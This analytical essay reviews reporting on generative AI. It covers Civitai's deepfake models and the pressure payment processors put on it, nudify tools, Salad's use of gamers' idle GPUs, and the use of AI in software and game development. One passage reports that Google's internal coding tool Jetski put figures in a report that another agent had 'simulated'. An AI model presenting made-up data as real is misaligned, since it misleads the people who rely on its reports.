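Most of this supports hosting sexual models or hosting likenesses, but it is a much weaker argument for hosting both with a payment system attached. Improving how a model draws hands doesn't require a LoRA of a particular influencer. Besides storing files, Civitai ran bounties, let users tip model makers and sold image generation. It could also moderate when it chose to. Hawkins and colleagues note that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for making CSAM, and they found no models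 for realistic images of minors. The users who made abusive images are responsible for them, but Civitai had known since at least August 2023 how its sexual models and likeness models could be combined, and it waited until May 2025 to remove one of the two kinds.

Maiberg also blames a16z. On the podcast, he said that Civitai had been spending more on computing than it earned, so a16z's investment had in effect paid for the abuse. Maier told him that Civitai had since roughly broken even. Maiberg acknowledged that a16z led the $5.1 million round but didn't supply all of it. The money helped keep the site running, which ties a16z to the abuse less directly than paying for particular images would.

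### Reporting, law and payment companies

The case that reporting had an effect is strongest for OctoML. Its executives had already discussed the images and chosen to continue, but OctoML left within days of the public finding out in December 2023.

The cause of the 2025 ban is less clear. Civitai cited the Take It Down Act, a US law signed that month against publishing nonconsensual intimate images, and the EU's AI Act. But as Transformer pointed out, neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make such images, so it's doubtful that the law required Civitai to delete the models. Civitai was more direct about money in its announcement, calling the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Maiberg agreed that this was "the real pressure".

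The payment companies' reasons for acting are unknown. Maiberg asked them, but none would confirm that it had made the demand. He suggested on the podcast that 404 Media's reporting had prompted the demand, because no other website had made the harm clear. This goes too far, since the Oxford researchers had published their count about two weeks before the ban. Two years of articles probably did make Civitai a riskier customer, but the timing fits several explanations.

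### Card companies and video games

Two months after the Civitai ban, Maiberg criticized the same kind of pressure. Steam, the largest store for PC games, had told developers that they must meet payment processors' standards, and Itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, had hidden or removed sexual games. Itch.io's founder blamed a campaign by the Australian anti-pornography group Collective Shout, according to Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors*. Aftermath noted that no payment company had said the campaign influenced it. 404 Media reported in *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* that Collective Shout based its claim about hundreds of rape and incest games on user-added tags.

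In Maiberg's 404 Media article *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, chair of New York University's Game Center, warned that "we're really hamstringing the future of arts and communication". *Creative Freedom vs. Corporate Gatekeeping* (illixion, 2025) quotes her warning. Many of Clark's students publish their first games on Itch.io.

Maiberg addressed the tension early in the article by distinguishing Civitai's models, which people were using to hurt someone, from other content that the payment companies had rejected. The distinction is sound because a sex game with invented characters has no victim in the way that a deepfake does. 404 Media had also criticized payment companies from the start, reporting in 2023 that Stripe processed payments for sites that produced nonconsensual AI pornography while refusing to serve sex workers (*Stripe Forbids Sex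 Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*).

However, the payment companies don't seem to draw the line where Maiberg does. Under pressure, Civitai first banned incest and fetish content, much of which depicts nobody real, and removed the models of real people only later. Someone judging by content can consistently welcome one result and deplore the other. But the same power produced both, and neither a website's users nor a game's developer can appeal to a company that won't say what it demanded.

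### Whether abuse fell or moved

Civitai was still adding new image generators in July 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*. It had withdrawn the core Stable Diffusion models from its generator because Stability AI banned sexual uses of its models from July 31, 2025 (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). Ghosh and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that sexual and non-sexual deepfakes still appeared to be on the site, despite its ban on depicting real people.

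The ban shrank the open supply of models, at least at first. The 5,000 reuploads that Maiberg found were about a tenth of the deleted models, and they were hard to find without the archivists' index. Tensor.Art, an obvious alternative, restricted pornography and celebrity models that July, also under pressure from payment processors, as he reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But volunteers were still uploading when he counted, and there seems to be no public recount of those files from 2026. Models that people had already downloaded or built into Telegram bots kept working. These counts also cover only models, and the number of abusive images could stay the same even if the number of models fell.

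Abusers also need LoRAs less than they did in 2023, because nudify apps can work from a single photograph. 404 Media reported on Instagram advertisements for these apps, and Apple removed several of the apps. Meta then sued the Hong Kong company behind one group of them, CrushAI, in June 2025 to stop it from advertising. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualized images of real people on X, and 37 US state attorneys general took action, according to Biometric Update. 404 Media may have overstated the scale in schools. It cited a survey in which 40% of students knew of an explicit deepfake of someone connected with their school, but Hawkins and colleagues give 15% for sexual deepfakes, and the higher figure probably includes deepfakes of every kind.

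Hugging Face had a similar problem with its Spaces, free web pages that run AI models for visitors. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind popular image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the nine models undressed the person on request. The researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message to everyone, and recorded what people asked for. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualize someone in a photograph, almost always a woman, and 6.7% of them targeted a minor.

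Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they never advertised their Spaces as sexual. It may not be one, since people whose requests had failed elsewhere may have been trying every new Space they could find. It is unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. But recognizable figures accounted for only 3.6% of requests, which suggests that Farid was right to warn about people with modest digital footprints.

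Maier's point about files at home doesn't apply to Hugging Face's Spaces, because they run online and Hugging Face itself powers many of them. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company to ask what it was doing about them. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cited Hugging Face's reported position that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That position has some merit, since each Space runs its own author's code, but the company could test Spaces from the outside, as a visitor would. A week after the letter, AI Forensics announced a prototype that did this and had automatically identified Spaces able to produce nonconsensual sexual images.

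## Generative AI in game and software development

Maiberg began as a games writer, but his articles about generative AI inside game studios are hard to find. His 404 Media stories about Unity, which makes a popular game engine, and Roblox, a game platform, cover new fees and a canceled awards ceremony. When he writes about games and AI together, he usually covers what AI companies get from players, such as spare computing power, or what people with AI tools try to sell to studios. He has reported in more detail on AI inside software companies.

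### Salad and the idle gaming PCs

The powerful graphics card (GPU) in a gaming PC is idle for most of the day, and it can also run Stable Diffusion. In *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop* (April 2024), Maiberg described how Salad rented these cards from players and supplied them to generative AI companies. Salad's program ran each customer's job in a container, an environment sealed off from Windows, and erased the container's contents when the job ended. Players earned a balance in dollars, which they spent in Salad's store, mostly on gift cards for games. The store also offered PayPal balances and digital Visa cards.

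The settings included a box for "Adult Content Workloads", which Salad had already ticked when Maiberg signed up. Moderators on Salad's Discord server said the box was off by default and that users in countries with anti-pornography laws couldn't turn it on. PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* supports Maiberg's account. Its writer also found adult work switched on during set-up and thought a new user could easily miss the option. Two separate tests are better evidence than the moderators' word, though the default could have varied by country.

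Even players who found the box and left it ticked couldn't tell whether they were generating pornography or harmless images. The moderators said Salad treated every Stable Diffusion job as adult content, and the container kept players from seeing the images. Salad never explained the blanket label to Maiberg, who guessed that the company couldn't see the images either. Players could refuse adult work, but Salad warned that they might sometimes earn "a little less".

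Civitai, one of Salad's customers, confirmed that Salad handled "a portion" of its image generation, but neither company would say how many images were involved. In March 2024 Salad's chief executive announced that the company was supplying just over a million GPU hours a month, equivalent to about 1,400 cards running nonstop. Civitai's founder replied that he was "happy to be a big part of this". Maiberg also found that users could easily get around Civitai's filter for sexual images of celebrities. The workaround stopped working on April 8, after he asked about it.

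Maiberg wrote that he had seen no evidence that Salad's computers had made nonconsensual images, only that it was possible. It is also an inference that they made pornography of some kind, but a strong one given how much of Civitai's output was sexual. PC Gamer objected that the rewards were for games popular with children. Neither outlet established how many of Salad's users were minors.

### Map scans and 3D models

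In November 2024, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World* that the game's developer, Niantic, was using players' data to build a "Large Geospatial Model". Just as a language model learns to predict the next word, Niantic's model would learn from millions of location-tagged images to predict what surrounds a device in the real world. Niantic had announced the model in a blog post and expected it to be used in robots and augmented reality glasses.

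Pokémon Go players were only partly unwitting when they helped train Niantic's AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that the game rewarded players from 2021 for scanning real places, but that they had to opt in and upload the recordings. They knew they were giving Niantic the scans, though probably few guessed what the company would build with them. In a follow-up for 404 Media, Maiberg reported that a Niantic executive could see governments and militaries buying the technology, while the company said it was still early days. Maiberg had therefore already raised the question of military use by June 2026, when Taylor reported that the model might help military drones find their position in war zones.

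In August 2026, Maiberg reported on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games and other visual work. He wrote in 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* that one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-generated, but that these models brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance* gives the exact figures as 17.6% of uploads and 1.1% of revenue.

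The gap is large, but the comparison is not like-for-like. CGTrader had accepted AI-generated models for only about a year, as Fortune (2026) noted, so they were competing with a catalog that human designers had been building for much longer. New human-made models may also sell poorly at first. CGTrader reports that top-rated models took 65.4% of revenue, which leaves little for average work of any kind. Maiberg's subheading, that buyers "are refusing to pay" for AI models, is therefore too strong. Weak sales also do not mean that studios avoid AI, since a studio that wants a generated chair can generate one itself.

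### What software workers report

In May 2026 Maiberg published *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* in 404 Media. Executives had been boasting about how much of their companies' code AI wrote. Google said AI wrote three quarters of its new code, and Microsoft's chief technology officer expected the share at Microsoft to reach 95% by 2030. Developers told Maiberg that their employers made them use AI tools, that fixing the output often took longer than writing the code themselves, and that they were losing their skills. A designer at a midsized company described hundreds of programmers using AI agents to make sweeping changes that nobody could properly check. The designer called the result a "rat's nest of tech debt", meaning code that works for now but will be hard to maintain.

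All of these people were anonymous, many because they feared their employers, and that fear is some evidence about their working conditions. They know what their managers demand, but their accounts are weak evidence of what AI can do, especially since the story drew on forums where disillusioned developers gather and included a request for developers "being pressured to use AI" to get in touch. Maiberg also wrote that the promised productivity hadn't led to more or better products, but he supported this with a list of layoffs, which doesn't show how many products companies made or how good they were.

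The claim about lost skills lies somewhere in between, because people can notice that they struggle with work they used to find easy but can't easily tell whether the cause is lost ability, lack of practice or boredom. Maiberg had earlier covered a Microsoft study for 404 Media which found that people who used AI more at work did less critical thinking. That fits what the developers said, although the correlation could also arise if people give AI their least demanding tasks.

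Three weeks later, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) on jokes that Google employees were posting on Memegen, an internal message board. He had seen dozens, and one employee guessed that colleagues had posted hundreds or even thousands in a year. In one joke, an employee asks Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, where it got the figures in a report, and Jetski replies that a second AI agent had "simulated" them. More than 400 people upvoted the post, a small number at a company with well over 100,000 employees. The screenshot is direct evidence that the tool once put made-up numbers in a report, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

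The interviews in the same article are more informative than the memes. One employee said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to testing, build times and human review. The employee was complaining about Google's processes and took for granted that AI produces code quickly, so the complaint doesn't fit that headline well. The employee also described pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI. If that is common, Google's estimates of time saved are unreliable too. Another employee, whose testing project had lost out to work on AI agents, felt burnt out and was looking for a new job.

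A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticize its tools and considers it critical to "maintain humans in the loop". After publication, Google asked 404 Media to run a new version of the statement without that phrase, according to an update by Maiberg that Willison quotes.

The evidence of pressure is stronger at Amazon, which had ranked employees by how much they used AI tools. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use the tools. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, Maiberg reported that employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and that some admitted to him that they had cheated. One cheated after being told in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Mediaweek.

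A senior Amazon executive largely confirmed what the employees said. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which draws on the Financial Times, quotes Senior Vice President Dave Treadwell telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Treadwell said the leaderboard had created extra costs. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had told employees their scores wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching. The review in Maiberg's story suggests they were right in at least one case.

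Fortune also described a leaderboard, built by a Meta employee, that ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens, or short pieces of text, their AI tools processed. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million tokens per person, far more than anyone could read in a month. Token counts measure how much AI a company consumes, but once employees compete on them, they no longer measure useful consumption. Maiberg reported for 404 Media that Microsoft later introduced budget limits for AI use while insisting that it still wanted to be an "AI-first" company.

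None of this establishes how good the tools are, and other developers are enthusiastic. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes an engineer who was skeptical at first and now guesses that a week's work takes two days. Newport also surveyed more than 300 developers, and most described a similar change in how they work. These accounts are also self-reported, presumably by people who chose to answer.

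Two of Maiberg's shorter stories for 404 Media offer mixed evidence about how well AI tools work. In 2024, the design software company Figma disabled an AI tool that had copied Apple's weather app, and its chief executive blamed himself for not insisting on better testing. In 2026, Maiberg wrote about Malus, a working piece of satire that uses AI to clone open source programs. It imitates a "clean room", in which one team describes what a program does and another writes new code from the description alone, to avoid copying the original. The satire depends on AI being able to write usable software.

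### The case for AI in games

Investors claim that AI will make games cheaper and faster to produce, and that it will make new kinds of games possible. Jonathan Lai (2023), in *The NeverEnding Game*, accepts the first claim but thinks the second is the bigger opportunity. He points out that games have used simpler forms of AI for decades, such as the program that generated Rogue's dungeons in 1980. Lai is a partner at a16z, which also invested in Civitai and runs a program for games startups, so he has a financial interest in the prediction. On its *Games AI* page, the firm goes further and promises a future in which makers "are limited only by their imaginations".

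Studios started with more modest tools such as Ghostwriter, which Ubisoft introduced in 2023 to draft "barks", the short lines that background characters say when a player does something nearby. Human writers edit the drafts, and Ubisoft's *The Convergence of AI and Creativity* (2023) argues that the tool gives them more time for the main story. By 2024 Nvidia and Inworld AI were offering technology for characters that improvise, which developers hoped would let players go off-script, according to Fortune (2024).

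By August 2026 people were making playable shooters by describing them to Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) quotes Matt Shumer, an AI investor who also builds games, predicting that anything "kind of possible today" will work properly within a year. The demos are strong evidence for the claim about cost, since one person can now build what used to take a team. They are weaker evidence for Lai's claim about new kinds of games, because many of them, including one called "Claude of Duty", imitate Call of Duty or Counter-Strike.

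Many players are nonetheless hostile to generative AI. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes PC gamers as "obstinately hostile" and reports that the developer of Arc Raiders, a hit caught up in the backlash, warned about it. Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve's Steam* treats AI as a good tool when artists choose it and it lets more creative people make games, but a bad one when it overrides artists' intentions or eliminates jobs.

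Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Fortnite's developer Epic Games, objects to telling players about AI use at all. Valve, which owns Steam, requires developers to disclose their use of AI, a rule Sweeney called "abhorrent" in October 2026. McFerran (2026), in *Epic's Tim Sweeney Doesn't Think Gamers Have a Right to Know*, quotes him comparing the disclosures to "mandatory political essays" that help a "hate mob" organize. Sweeney thinks the disclosures may cost developers more than the 30% of revenue that Valve takes. He has a commercial interest in the issue because Epic uses generative AI in Fortnite and runs a store that competes with Steam.

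Sweeney's best point is that AI disclosures differ from age ratings, which tell parents what is in a game. Two identical pictures would need different labels if a person had painted one and a model had generated the other. But buyers often care how something was made, and if a disclosure lowers sales, it does so because the information matters to them. Sweeney gave no figures for the lost revenue, and Arc Raiders sold very well during a dispute about AI.

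### What a Steam disclosure measures

Valve introduced the disclosures in January 2024, and 1.7% of that month's new games carried one. The share reached 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026, according to McFerran's *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (2026). It was 40.1% for January through October 2026. These figures come from a Reddit user's count of more than 63,000 games, not from Valve, but other counts are broadly consistent with them. Insider Gaming's *Nearly 20% Of New Steam Games In 2025 Use Generative AI* (2025) reports that the firm Totally Human Media found disclosures on about a fifth of the games released in the first part of 2025. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* found them on 120 of the more than 300 new games released in one week of June 2026.

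A disclosure is a developer's own statement that players will encounter AI-generated material in the game or on its store page. It doesn't measure how much of the game AI made. GamingOnLinux (2026) reported that the rule also covers marketing materials on the store page, so a developer who generated one banner counts the same as one who generated every character.

Counts based on developers' AI disclosures mostly leave out programming tools. According to GamingOnLinux, Valve reworded its disclosure form in January 2026 to say that "efficiency gains" were not its focus and that it wanted to know about content such as artwork, sound, narrative and localization. A studio whose programmers use AI all day can therefore have nothing to disclose. Some developers also hide their use of AI to avoid backlash. For both reasons, the share of games made with some help from AI is probably well above half.

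The trend is harder to interpret than the totals. The 1.7% dates from the month the rule began, when many developers had probably not yet filled in the form, so some of the early growth came from more developers complying with the rule. If the 2026 rewording had any effect, it should have lowered the share, which makes the near doubling since October 2025 more striking. But the share counts a hobbyist's first game the same as a blockbuster, so it can't show how much of what people play contains AI-generated material. It will also rise if AI lets more people release small games quickly, even if established studios change nothing.
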